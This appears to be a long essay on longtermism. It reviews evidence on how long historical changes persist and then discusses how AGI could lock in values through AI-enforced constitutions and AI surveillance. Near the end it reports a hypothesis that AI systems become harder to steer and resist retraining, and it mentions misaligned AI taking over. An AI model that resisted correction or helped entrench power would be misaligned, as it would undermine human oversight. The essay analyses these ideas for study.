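From 1573 to 1812, Spanish authorities in Peru and Bolivia ran a forced labour system called the mita. More than 200 indigenous communities inside a fixed boundary had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, while those outside sent nobody. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares districts on either side of part of that boundary. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. If a rule stops applying at a sharp line and everything else changes only gradually across it, the rule probably caused any sudden difference at the line.

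Dell chose a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where the altitude and ethnic mix were similar on both sides. In 1572, just before the mita began, Spanish officials had assessed how much tax each community could afford, and their assessments were about the same on both sides too.

Almost 190 years after the mita ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less than those outside, and children there were about six percentage points more likely to have stunted growth. The consumption figure is less secure because it comes from fewer than 1,500 households in 71 districts, while the stunting figure comes from the heights of about 159,000 schoolchildren. When Dell controlled for location in the most flexible way, using latitude and longitude, the consumption estimate stayed about the same, but its margin of error ran from roughly 49% lower to 11% higher.

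Dell attributes the effect to Spanish policy, which kept large estates out of the mita districts. Landowners elsewhere had secure property and political connections, and they lobbied for roads. Peru broke up the estates in the 1970s, but small farmers still use the roads to reach markets. The mita's effect has therefore lasted first through land ownership and then through roads, and building roads in the mita districts might remove much of what is left.

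Migration may explain part of the gap. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found 47% fewer surnames in mita districts today than in the others, which suggests that the mita changed where people settled. If healthier or more skilled people fled the mita, they made one district poorer and its neighbour richer. Comparing the two districts would then overstate the harm to Peru as a whole, which is the harm that matters to a longtermist.

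Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), asked whether the slave trades still affect how much Africans trust one another. They combined records of how many people slavers took from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 countries. Members of heavily raided groups trusted their relatives, neighbours and local councils less. The effect was modest. One standard deviation more exposure lowered trust by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

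Groups that were already mistrustful might have been easier to raid, so Nunn and Wantchekon also predicted each group's losses from its distance to the coast, and got similar results. Most of the effect seemed to come from people's own beliefs and norms, not from the quality of the institutions around them.

Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that ploughing, which takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe, may have pushed women out of the fields and led people to believe that women belong at home. Using ethnographic records of more than 1,200 groups, they estimated what share of each country's population had ancestors who ploughed. After adjusting for other differences, they found that women's participation in paid work was more than ten percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors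 had ploughed than where no one's had. The daughters of immigrants to the United States showed the same pattern, even though they had grown up there.

The plough's effect may be thousands of years old, but it doesn't seem very contingent. Societies tended to adopt the plough where the land suited crops like wheat and barley, so different decisions by a few early farmers would probably have changed little.

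The example with the longest gap between two dated events comes from Germany. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many towns murdered their Jewish neighbours, whom they blamed for the plague. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) studied about 325 towns that had medieval Jewish communities. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews occurred in about 8% of the towns with plague-era pogroms and about 1% of the others. Voters in the first group were also more likely to support the Nazi Party in 1928.

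Remarkably, a difference survived for nearly six centuries, even though many of these towns had no Jewish residents for much of that time. However, more than nine in ten towns with medieval pogroms had no recorded attack in the 1920s, and the comparison rests on only about twenty towns that did. The link was also weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. If openness to outsiders erases old attitudes, they should persist less in a world where people and ideas move more freely.

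### Neighbouring places resemble one another

Neighbouring places tend to be alike in income, religion, climate and almost everything else. Kelly (2019) argued in *The standard errors of persistence* that this similarity can make the results of persistence studies look far more certain than they are.

Economists often judge a result by its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. By convention, a result is significant if its t-statistic is above about 2, since chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose a study covers 300 towns that form thirty clusters of ten nearly identical neighbours. The study really has about thirty independent observations. Treating all 300 towns as independent makes the standard error about three times too small, so a reported t-statistic of 4 should be about 1.3.

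Broad geographic trends can also mislead. If a country's incomes rise from south to north, and medieval monasteries happened to be more common in the north, monasteries will appear to predict modern wealth even if they had nothing to do with it.

Kelly first generated pairs of random noise variables in which nearby points had similar values. The t-statistics for the relationship between the two variables were often very large. Kelly then took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable with such noise. In many cases, the noise explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did.

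A follow-up, *Understanding persistence* (2020), examined 25 studies. Fourteen reported t-statistics above 3.3, which chance should produce about once in a thousand tries, and six reported values above 5.1. When Kelly applied three basic checks for spatial trends, the estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant.

These checks don't show that the effects are unreal. If slave raids became steadily rarer away from the coast, controlling for a trend from coast to interior would remove some of the real effect along with any false one. A study can also avoid much of the problem by comparing close neighbours, as Dell did at the mita boundary and Voigtländer and Voth did by matching nearby towns. Voth defended the field in *Persistence: Myth and Mystery* (2021), disputing how widespread the problem is.

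Since then, much of the work has been on better ways to calculate the margin of error. In *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, Kelly proposed judging a historical variable by how often it predicts an outcome better than synthetic noise with the same spatial pattern. If 80 out of 1,000 noise maps predicted modern trust better than slave exports did, the result would miss the usual 5% standard. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, introduced a regression procedure to deal with spatial trends. DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues (2025), in *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation*, used the many other data that researchers usually have on the same places to estimate which places tend to vary together. Different corrections can give very different answers, so it is still unclear how many of the original findings will hold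 up.

### Looking for traces that survived

Even if every published result were right, the collection would be a poor guide to how often effects last, because economists choose events that they suspect had lasting effects, and journals prefer to publish positive findings. False positives add to the problem. Suppose economists investigate 200 old institutions, ten of which still have effects today. If they detect all ten and get false positives for 5% of the rest, they will have about twenty significant results, half of them false. If only those results are published, readers won't learn about the roughly 180 institutions with no significant result.

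Large effects can disappear quickly. According to the historian Fabian Drixler, perhaps a third of all lives in parts of eighteenth-century eastern Japan ended in infanticide, and many villagers considered the practice acceptable or even right. Local governments began to monitor pregnancies and pay poor parents to raise their children. By 1850 a typical couple there was bringing up four or five children, and the population had started to grow.

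The geneticist David Reich reports that some Indian groups have lived beside their neighbours for thousands of years while almost never marrying them. In at least some cases, intermarriage must have been below 1% per generation. Each generation enforced this custom on its own children, which is one way a custom can survive without a central authority.

Neither example shows how common persistence is. To learn that, we need a list of past decisions compiled without regard to their later effects, preferably including some that could easily have gone the other way.

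### Close referendums

State referendums in the United States come close to this, because officials record failed proposals as well as successful ones. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter?*, describes a study of more than 800 state policies decided by close votes since 1900. Each result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%.

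When a proposal gets 50.3% or 49.7% of the vote, the weather on polling day might have decided whether it passed. Policies that narrowly passed should therefore resemble those that narrowly failed in popularity, importance and everything else. If more of the policies that passed are in force decades later, passing must have made the difference. This is regression discontinuity again, using a vote threshold instead of a line on a map.

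A hundred years after a referendum, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Passing therefore raised a policy's chance of being in force a century later by about 40 percentage points.

The effect faded mainly because supporters of the failed policies tried again. By the end of the century, about one in five of the successful policies were no longer in force, but nearly two in five of the failed ones had become law. Most of this catching up happened in the first few years or decades, and the gap closed much more slowly after that. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found similar behaviour in local votes on preserving land. Municipalities that narrowly rejected a proposal later held an average of about 0.5 more referendums than those that narrowly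 approved one.

Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of passing a policy has a half-life of about fifty years. Because the effect fades more slowly over time, he thinks a policy that passes is in force for at least a hundred more years, on average, than if it had failed. Charities that campaign for new laws often assume a gain of about five years.

One reader objected that these charities may choose a short period to allow for other ways a law's benefits shrink. A law can stay on the books after technology has made it irrelevant, or a different law with much the same effect can pass after the first is rejected. Freitas-Groff accepted the point but still thought 50 to 100 years was a reasonable assumption for most issues.

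The hundred-year figure can come only from votes held before the mid-1920s, which are a small part of the sample. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns in acts of Congress, state legislation and referendums in other countries, but those samples were smaller and covered less time. When Congress rejected a proposal, it often passed a weaker version later, and something similar happened with taxes. Persistence may be lower wherever politicians can compromise on an amount instead of choosing between yes and no.

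Findings from close votes may also not apply to lopsided ones. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) makes this point about referendums on school spending. Narrow approvals raised local house prices, but decisive ones might have had a larger, smaller or even opposite effect. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect of passing a policy with more than 55% support was about a quarter smaller after a century, since popular policies are more likely to pass eventually anyway.

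On the other hand, getting a neglected idea onto the ballot could have a larger effect than tipping a close vote. Supporters of a proposal that narrowly fails can try again, but there may be no later attempt at one that nobody would otherwise have proposed. Freitas-Groff estimates the effect of a successful campaign of this kind at around 60 percentage points, but this relies on the strong assumption that a first attempt and a later one have the same effect.

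### Why the laws stayed in force

Freitas-Groff rated each policy's importance and collected official forecasts of its cost, but neither measure predicted how long the effect lasted. This suggests that the effect didn't last just because the policies were too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. Leaving out obsolete laws made the effect larger, so they don't explain it either. The results were similar across topics and for left-wing and right-wing policies.

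Freitas-Groff found no evidence that laws last because people come to support them after living with them, or because they create groups that depend on them and will defend them. The best explanation seemed to be that an issue reaches the ballot when unusually many people care about it, and then they lose interest. Policies that directly affected more people, or that had received more news coverage beforehand, persisted less.

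This finding is a problem for both sides. The critic who told Beckstead that later people would repair any flaw they could was too optimistic, at least about a century of American law. Voters could have changed many of these policies and didn't, whether or not they still agreed with them. But inattention is unlikely to protect a policy for a million years. If an issue regained public attention once every 500 years, with a one-in-five chance each time of erasing the original vote's effect, that effect would last about 2,500 years on average.

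Close elections can have lasting effects in another way. According to an LSE article (2015), voters who are almost evenly split between two candidates for Congress may keep re-electing the winner for decades. The winner keeps voting in much the same way, even when the district is moderate and disagrees. That effect is strong, but it lasts only as long as one person's career.

The importance of public attention also suggests that Freitas-Groff's results may not apply to the changes longtermists care about most. A technical rule about bonds can survive because nobody thinks about it, but it is harder for people to forget their society's basic values or its treatment of a large and unhappy class of people.

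### The abolition of slavery

Historians can't compare a Britain that narrowly abolished slavery with one that narrowly failed to, so they have to ask what caused abolition and whether the same causes would have operated anyway. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses abolition as his main example of a moral change that might not have happened.

He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who asks in *Moral Capital* (2006) why a campaign against the slave trade began in Britain in the 1780s. Many people had long disapproved of slavery without organising against it. Brown's explanation depends heavily on the American War of Independence. British writers mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British merchants had shipped the slaves to them. These accusations made slavery a test of national virtue. After losing the war, some Britons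 saw opposition to the slave trade as a way to restore their country's moral standing.

The war also separated the slaveholders of the American mainland from those of the Caribbean, so Parliament faced a smaller slaveholding lobby. Quakers, a small Protestant group that had recently turned against slaveholding, did much of the early organising. Nine of the twelve founders of the society that began the national campaign in 1787 were Quakers. Brown thinks there might have been no such movement if Britain had kept its mainland American colonies or the Quakers had remained divided about slavery.

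In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery for economic reasons, when the Caribbean plantations were in decline and British industrialists no longer needed them. If so, slavery would have ended sooner or later even without the Quakers. But Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) argued that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. In 1833 the government also agreed to pay slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its yearly spending.

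MacAskill takes this as strong evidence against the idea that Britain abolished slavery to save money. But a weaker economic explanation is still possible. Industry may have given wealth and votes to people who owned no slaves and so had less to lose by listening to the campaigners.

Other historians stress wider cultural changes. David Brion Davis traced antislavery thought to religious and philosophical movements that reached well beyond Britain, and argued that condemning slavery also helped employers present wage labour as free. Thomas Haskell suggested that long-distance trade taught people to think about the remote consequences of their actions, and so to feel responsible for the suffering of strangers. If either is right, the war and the Quakers may have affected when abolition happened more than whether it did.

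Events outside Britain give this view some support. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791 and forced France to concede abolition, which it extended to its other colonies in 1794. Their revolt is especially hard to attribute to British petitions. But the cases weren't all independent, since Quakers were also active in Pennsylvania, which passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780. France also restored slavery in 1802 in colonies it still controlled.

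Brown's argument is about one movement in one country, and it leaves open how long the world would have waited for another. Suppose that without the British campaign, each generation of 25 years had a 5% chance of producing a successful movement. The average wait would have been 500 years, which would have meant misery for an enormous number of people, but abolition would still have had an 87% chance of happening within a thousand years. Someone could agree with everything Brown says about the 1780s and still think that abolition was almost inevitable within a million years. On that view, the campaigners achieved what Ord calls an advancement rather than a permanent enhancement.

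Abolition counts as a permanent change of course only if there was a substantial chance that slavery would otherwise never have ended. Industrialisation alone might not have ended it. Enslaved people worked in factories and mines in the American South, and both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions to work in the twentieth century. Slaveholders with modern weapons and surveillance might have been much harder to defeat than those of 1833. This worry is reasonable, but Brown's evidence about the eighteenth century can't settle what slaveholders could have done with later technology.

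### From centuries to a million years

The evidence is good enough to conclude that social changes don't usually disappear within a few years. The strongest evidence is the study of referendums, because it includes referendums that failed and comes close to a random experiment. Some attitudes and institutions also seem to have left traces for several centuries, though the statistical criticism makes it hard to say how many. None of this evidence shows that an effect will last for a meaningful fraction of a million years.

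Extending Freitas-Groff's result in three ways shows the difficulty. First, suppose the effect of a vote fades at a constant rate, leaving 40% after a century. Second, suppose half of all policies lose 5% of their remaining effect each year and the other half lose 0.25%. Third, suppose the rate of fading keeps falling after the first few years, so that the remaining effect halves each time a policy's age grows tenfold.

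| Years after the vote | Constant rate | Half fade quickly, half slowly | Rate keeps falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 48% | 49% |
| 100 | 40% | 39% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 4% | 20% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 2.5% |

A constant rate of fading fits badly, since Freitas-Groff finds that about half of the effect is gone after fifty years. The other two models fit the first century almost equally well. But over a million years, a vote adds an average of about 210 years of the policy if half of the policies fade slowly, and about 36,000 years if the rate of fading keeps falling.

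If an effect fades more and more slowly over a century, that is weak evidence that it could last indefinitely. The fragile policies may disappear first, leaving sturdier ones that then disappear at their own steady rate. More referendums from the same period wouldn't resolve this, because referendums don't go back far enough to show whether the sturdier policies last.

To choose between these extrapolations, we need to know what would keep the rate of change close to zero. The processes in these studies don't seem able to do that. Roads wear out, parents stop teaching their children old prejudices, and voters eventually take an interest in a law they had forgotten. Even writing is only about 5,000 years old, which is half a per cent of a million years.

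But the historical record can't rule out much greater persistence either. In every society that historians and economists have studied, the people who made and enforced the rules died within about a century, and others with different experiences took over. The rates of change we can measure come from those societies, and they may not apply to one in which rulers, or machines acting for them, could carry out the same intentions indefinitely.

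## How present values could become permanent

In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. Nobody can predict where the bouncing ball will land, but it always settles somewhere. Whether history will also settle depends on what caused past upheavals and whether those causes will last.

### Why societies have kept changing

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives four main reasons why past governments didn't last. The first is foreign interference. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years before its enemies destroyed it. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns, but the arrival of an American fleet in 1853 led it to rearm. The second reason is new technology, which can favour new values. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably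 made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. The third is rebellion. Rebels have overthrown many governments, often because soldiers joined them or stood aside. The fourth is that leaders die, leaving power to people with other ideas.

It isn't clear how much the deaths of leaders contribute to changes in a society's values. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power for other reasons first.

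Advanced technology could weaken all four causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Inventions would become rarer as less remained to invent, machines could replace soldiers who might mutiny, and medicine might stop ageing. But weakening only some of the causes wouldn't make a government permanent. If each cause had a 1% chance per year of ending a government, the government would last about 25 years on average, and removing three of the causes would extend that only to a century. To last a million years on average, it would need to cut the combined risk to about one in a million per year.

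### An AGI that enforces a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could reduce nearly all of these risks at once. MacAskill explains their proposal by imagining a government or alliance that has no military rival and wants to fix a constitution for ever. It would take four steps:

1. Engineers build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. The government lets the AGI run the country, or gives it an army and police force of machines that obey the constitution. The machines stop anyone from building others that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
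3. Engineers store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, the government restarts an original copy to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A stored mind could answer new questions, which written laws can't do. We can read the Bible, for example, but we can't ask its authors about technologies they never imagined.

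Storing the copies seems to be the easy part. If each of ten copies had a 1% chance of damage per century, and engineers replaced damaged copies at the end of each century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be 10^−20. Over a million years, the chance would still be 10^−16. However, this assumes that the copies fail independently, and a global war or a flaw in their shared design could affect all of them.

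It is harder to prevent the AGI's goals from changing as it learns. An AGI running a country has to learn new facts, and if its values are mixed up with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be, experience could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could restart several original copies, describe the case to each one differently, and check whether they agreed. If they didn't, it could choose a safe option and avoid the question in future. In the extreme, it could ban philosophy or stop technological progress.

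A dominant government could also assign a loyal AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues noted that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, watching everyone would cost about $88,000 per person per year, or roughly seven times the world's annual income. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7% of that income. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody could secretly build devastating weapons or leave for space and found a rival power.

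The proposal doesn't need a single ruler. Two countries could have their machines enforce a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's machines would obey it.

The first step is the weakest part of the proposal because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AGI a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues expect this version of the problem to be easier than the usual one, because the AGI wouldn't need to be smarter than people and a government without rivals could spend years testing it. They also expect that if people build AGI without solving the problem, machines with the wrong goals will take over. The usual turnover of human governments would probably end in that case too.

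Their claim is about what is possible, not what is likely. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could do so by stagnating completely. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, unless it meets aliens, but admit they can't rule out every source of drift.

### Star systems and first claims

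Even if no government ever rules everyone, the borders between rival powers might stop moving. This could happen under defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than taking it. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. Forethought's 2026 paper suggests that defenders of star systems could keep it, because the systems are enormously far apart, attackers would struggle to hit specific targets across light years, and defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

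In a 2026 talk, Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents a more detailed analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. It considers a war between the civilisations of two neighbouring galaxies. Each civilisation uses the energy of all the stars in its galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent.

The attackers might combine the power of their stars into a laser of 10^35 watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. (Wiblin says microseconds, but his figures imply a millisecond.) The beam would arrive without warning. But if the galaxies were 2.5 million light years apart, the attackers would see each target where it had been 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to get there. They could hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but not habitats that kept changing course at random.

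Missiles could steer towards such habitats, but a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defenders could use that time to push it slightly off course, which would take far less energy than launching it.

Invasion ships would do worse, because they would have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that these ships would also have to carry fuel for braking. If stopping one tonne of ship took nine tonnes of fuel, the attackers would need to launch ten tonnes to land one.

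Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Settling space might take a few million years and determine who controls nearly all resources for billions of years afterwards.

This analysis gives only partial support to Forethought's claim about star systems, because the defenders' advantage comes largely from distance. Neighbouring stars can be only four light years apart. A laser fired over that distance would be aimed using information that was eight years old when the beam hit, rather than five million years old, and defenders would have about five months' warning of a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light. They would also need to have spread out into moving habitats beforehand, which Wiblin says would use energy somewhat less efficiently than structures built around stars. A group that arrived first might lose its star to a stronger group before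 it had spread out. An unforeseen weapon could also change the balance between attack and defence.

Attackers may already have the advantage near Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology, moving and supplying spacecraft, and tracking objects all favour the attacker. Countries might therefore fight over the solar system before anyone held a star that was easy to defend.

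If defence does become dominant, the rules for claiming stars will matter for as long as owners want to keep their stars. MacAskill considers several possible rules. If people can keep whatever they reach first, the most powerful groups at the time will own nearly everything. An auction would favour the richest, and a more principled system might still rest on a mistake. Owners could later trade stars or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one. So groups with good and bad aims could keep their shares for billions of years, as the argument about dividing the future between groups requires.

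The first claims in space could come soon after AGI. MacAskill says the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

### Longer lives and designed minds

Values could also last because the people who hold them live on. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with duplicates. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of one person could come into conflict, because human goals are partly self-centred and each copy might pursue its own happiness.

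Even rulers who die could design successors who share their values. If they designed the rest of the population too, they wouldn't need secret police, because everyone would sincerely support them. Values could also become permanent in a democracy if parents could choose their children's moral views. Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones think differently. If moral progress works the same way, parents who chose their children's views might end it.

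People might also make their own beliefs and preferences permanent. A religious believer could make their faith immune to evidence, and a party member could do the same with their political beliefs to prove their loyalty. Social pressure might make such choices common even among people who weren't extremists. Some preferences would also be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to obey them. These choices would affect the far future mainly if the people who made them kept power for a very long time.

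A person or small group that took control of the world would face as little outside pressure as Forethought's immortal dictator. MacAskill thinks people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic.

### Lock-in escape velocity

None of these methods has to work perfectly at first. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who can make themselves secure for only 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. If each period of security is long enough to prepare a longer one, short-term power becomes permanent, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

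If the leaders had a 10% chance of losing power in every decade, they would have only a 0.5% chance of lasting 500 years. But if the first period was a decade, each later period was twice as long as the one before, and the chance was 10% in each period, they would have about a 17% chance of lasting more than a million years. If the chance also halved from one period to the next, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

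However, rulers have always used their power to get more of it, and none has yet made their rule permanent. The argument works only if something makes each period safer for rulers than the last, and better AI is the main candidate. AGI might also give rulers a stronger motive to entrench themselves. If it packed a century of change into ten years, a government that would otherwise have lasted fifty years might last only five. Finnveden and colleagues argue that leaders might therefore need much more stable institutions just to stay in power for a normal human lifetime. Once they had built these, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

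The founders of such an institution also wouldn't have to decide everything at the start. They could begin by preventing wars and make particular laws or values permanent decades later.

Events before AGI could therefore have permanent effects. A dictator who took power ten years before AGI would need to hold on only until AGI made it possible to stay longer. Good institutions could also last this way. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may already have shaped the far future. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years, and they could become permanent if the United States leads in AI and builds AGI-enforced institutions based on them.

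How much of today's influence survives until then depends partly on when AGI arrives. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus listed October 2032 as its forecast for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Its demanding definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the two-state model with a 1% chance of switching each year, a reform made in 2026 would still have 89% of its effect in 2032 and 62% in 2050. If switching stopped at either date, the remaining effect would be permanent.

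### Ways a lock might fail

An AGI that enforced a constitution would have to apply it to a world its drafters had never seen. For example, the constitution might protect "persons", and somebody might later make a million copies of one mind. Restarting the original AGI might not settle the case, because it would first have to learn a lot about the new world, and what it learned might change its idea of a person. Over a long enough time, AGIs that still enforced the same words might come to mean something very different by them.

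The institution could refuse to consider any question that made its copies disagree, but the list of forbidden questions might keep growing. A civilisation confined to Earth might survive with such a list, but one with rivals in space might fall behind. Finnveden and colleagues also allow that institutions that keep reflecting on their values might all reach similar conclusions, in which case only those that refused to reflect could keep very different values.

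Another possible weakness is that rational agents sometimes act at random. Guards who vary their patrols are harder to evade, and an agent that doesn't know which method works best can learn by trying several. Over millions of years, a random choice might break the system the agent was meant to protect. But an institution could allow randomness in its patrols without allowing it in decisions about its constitution. If the yearly chance of a fatal accident were one in a billion, the institution would have a 99.9% chance of surviving a million years. At one in ten thousand, it would last about 10,000 years on average.

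Powerful people may also prefer to keep their options open. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal even its founders could never change. Still, a government that wanted to protect free debate indefinitely would have to stop everyone else from ending it. It might need much of the same machinery as a dictatorship, but it would let people change course through votes or moral reflection.

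MacAskill expects some rulers to try to entrench their values because many have tried before. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics, which shows how quickly a successor can reverse such a policy.

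There is a more general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If each year brings some fixed chance of entering a state that society never leaves, society will almost certainly enter one in the end. But we can't tell from this whether that will happen this century or in fifty thousand years, when the effects of today's choices may have faded.

### Evidence from present AI systems

Researchers have begun to study whether AI can make beliefs harder to change without anyone intending it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a feedback loop between people and chatbots. Users tell a chatbot what they think, and developers train new versions on what users wrote. The chatbot then repeats common opinions to users, who treat them as independent confirmation.

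In their mathematical model, one AI advises N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps making new measurements. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. The group settles on a confident but false answer if:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Each trip around the loop multiplies the old evidence by the number on the left. When that number is above 1, the old evidence grows exponentially and outweighs the new measurements, which add up at a steady rate. When it is below 1, the old evidence fades and the group finds the truth. With 100 people and equal weights, the number exceeds 1 if each weight is above 0.1. But people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, and the model assumes that nobody ever notices the AI has been learning from them.

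Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The same model played an expert who summarised the group's opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good, the group converged near one end of the scale. This supports the mechanism, but using one model for every person may have exaggerated the convergence, because people don't all respond to an argument in the same way.

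Their real-world data came from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in what users wrote, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop narrows people's thinking, the trend in variety should turn downwards when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. On their main measure, it did at all three version changes they could test.

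The rest of the evidence was mixed. On the same measure, variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the researchers followed the most active users and controlled for other differences, all six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. People may have changed what they used the chatbot for. A year of data also can't show whether the effect would last, and some users might recover their variety if they stopped trusting the chatbot or switched to another.

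An AI system's values might also become harder to change. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that AI systems will become harder to steer as they grow more competent and more aware of their situation, and that this shift will be sudden. One proposed test is to retrain a model to stop refusing a certain kind of request and measure how much its other abilities decline. If the hypothesis is right, this loss should grow much faster after the shift. Resistance to change would help a government that wanted its AGI to stay loyal, but it would also make mistakes in the AGI's values harder to correct. Even if a system resisted deliberate retraining, its values might still drift over a million years of learning.

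### How much this century could settle

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possibilities are spread around their average. For example, if the future is now equally likely to be worthless or perfect, the variance would fall by a third if events by 2100 moved the chance of perfection to either 79% or 21%. It would also fall by a third on average if events had a one-in-three chance of settling which outcome occurs and otherwise changed nothing.

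He attributes most of the expected fall in variance to events other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humanity. In 2025 he cited Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, and he thinks AGI would probably lead to explosive technological progress. His figure of one third is a judgement of how all the mechanisms combine, not a calculation from these forecasts, and someone who doubted that AGI would keep its goals could reasonably choose a much lower figure. The variance could also fall without anyone being able to steer the result, as it would if a coin toss settled the future.

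Forethought's claim that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction is also a judgement, and a more modest one than it may seem. If the chance of extinction were 1%, a 1% chance of lock-in would make the claim true. If that lock-in removed a tenth of the future's value, the expected loss would be a tenth of that from extinction. A persistence sceptic still has to put the chance of lasting lock-in much lower than 1%, because even a chance of one in ten thousand made a large difference in the two-state model.

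## Whether the direction of long-run effects can be foreseen

A lasting effect, however large, can guide a decision only if people have some evidence about whether it will make the future better or worse. Many everyday acts probably have enormous effects on the far future, but hardly anyone can tell whether those effects will be good or bad.

### Chance effects and tendencies

Trivial acts, such as helping a stranger across the road, have large effects mainly because they change who is born. A delay of a few seconds changes which sperm fertilises an egg, and everything the child goes on to do is partly a result of the act.

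Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that the number of people whose existence depends on an act grows with each generation. She therefore rejects the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's comparison of remote effects to the furthest ripples on a pond, which soon become too small to matter. She also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects will nearly cancel. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse. The expected total is zero, but the actual total will on average be about 80 units from zero, or about 800 with a million effects.

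A slight tendency changes the expected total. If each effect has a 50.1% chance of being good, a million of them have an expected total of +2,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000. With only 10,000 effects, the expected total is +20 and the standard deviation is 100, so the act could easily do harm overall. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of effects, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

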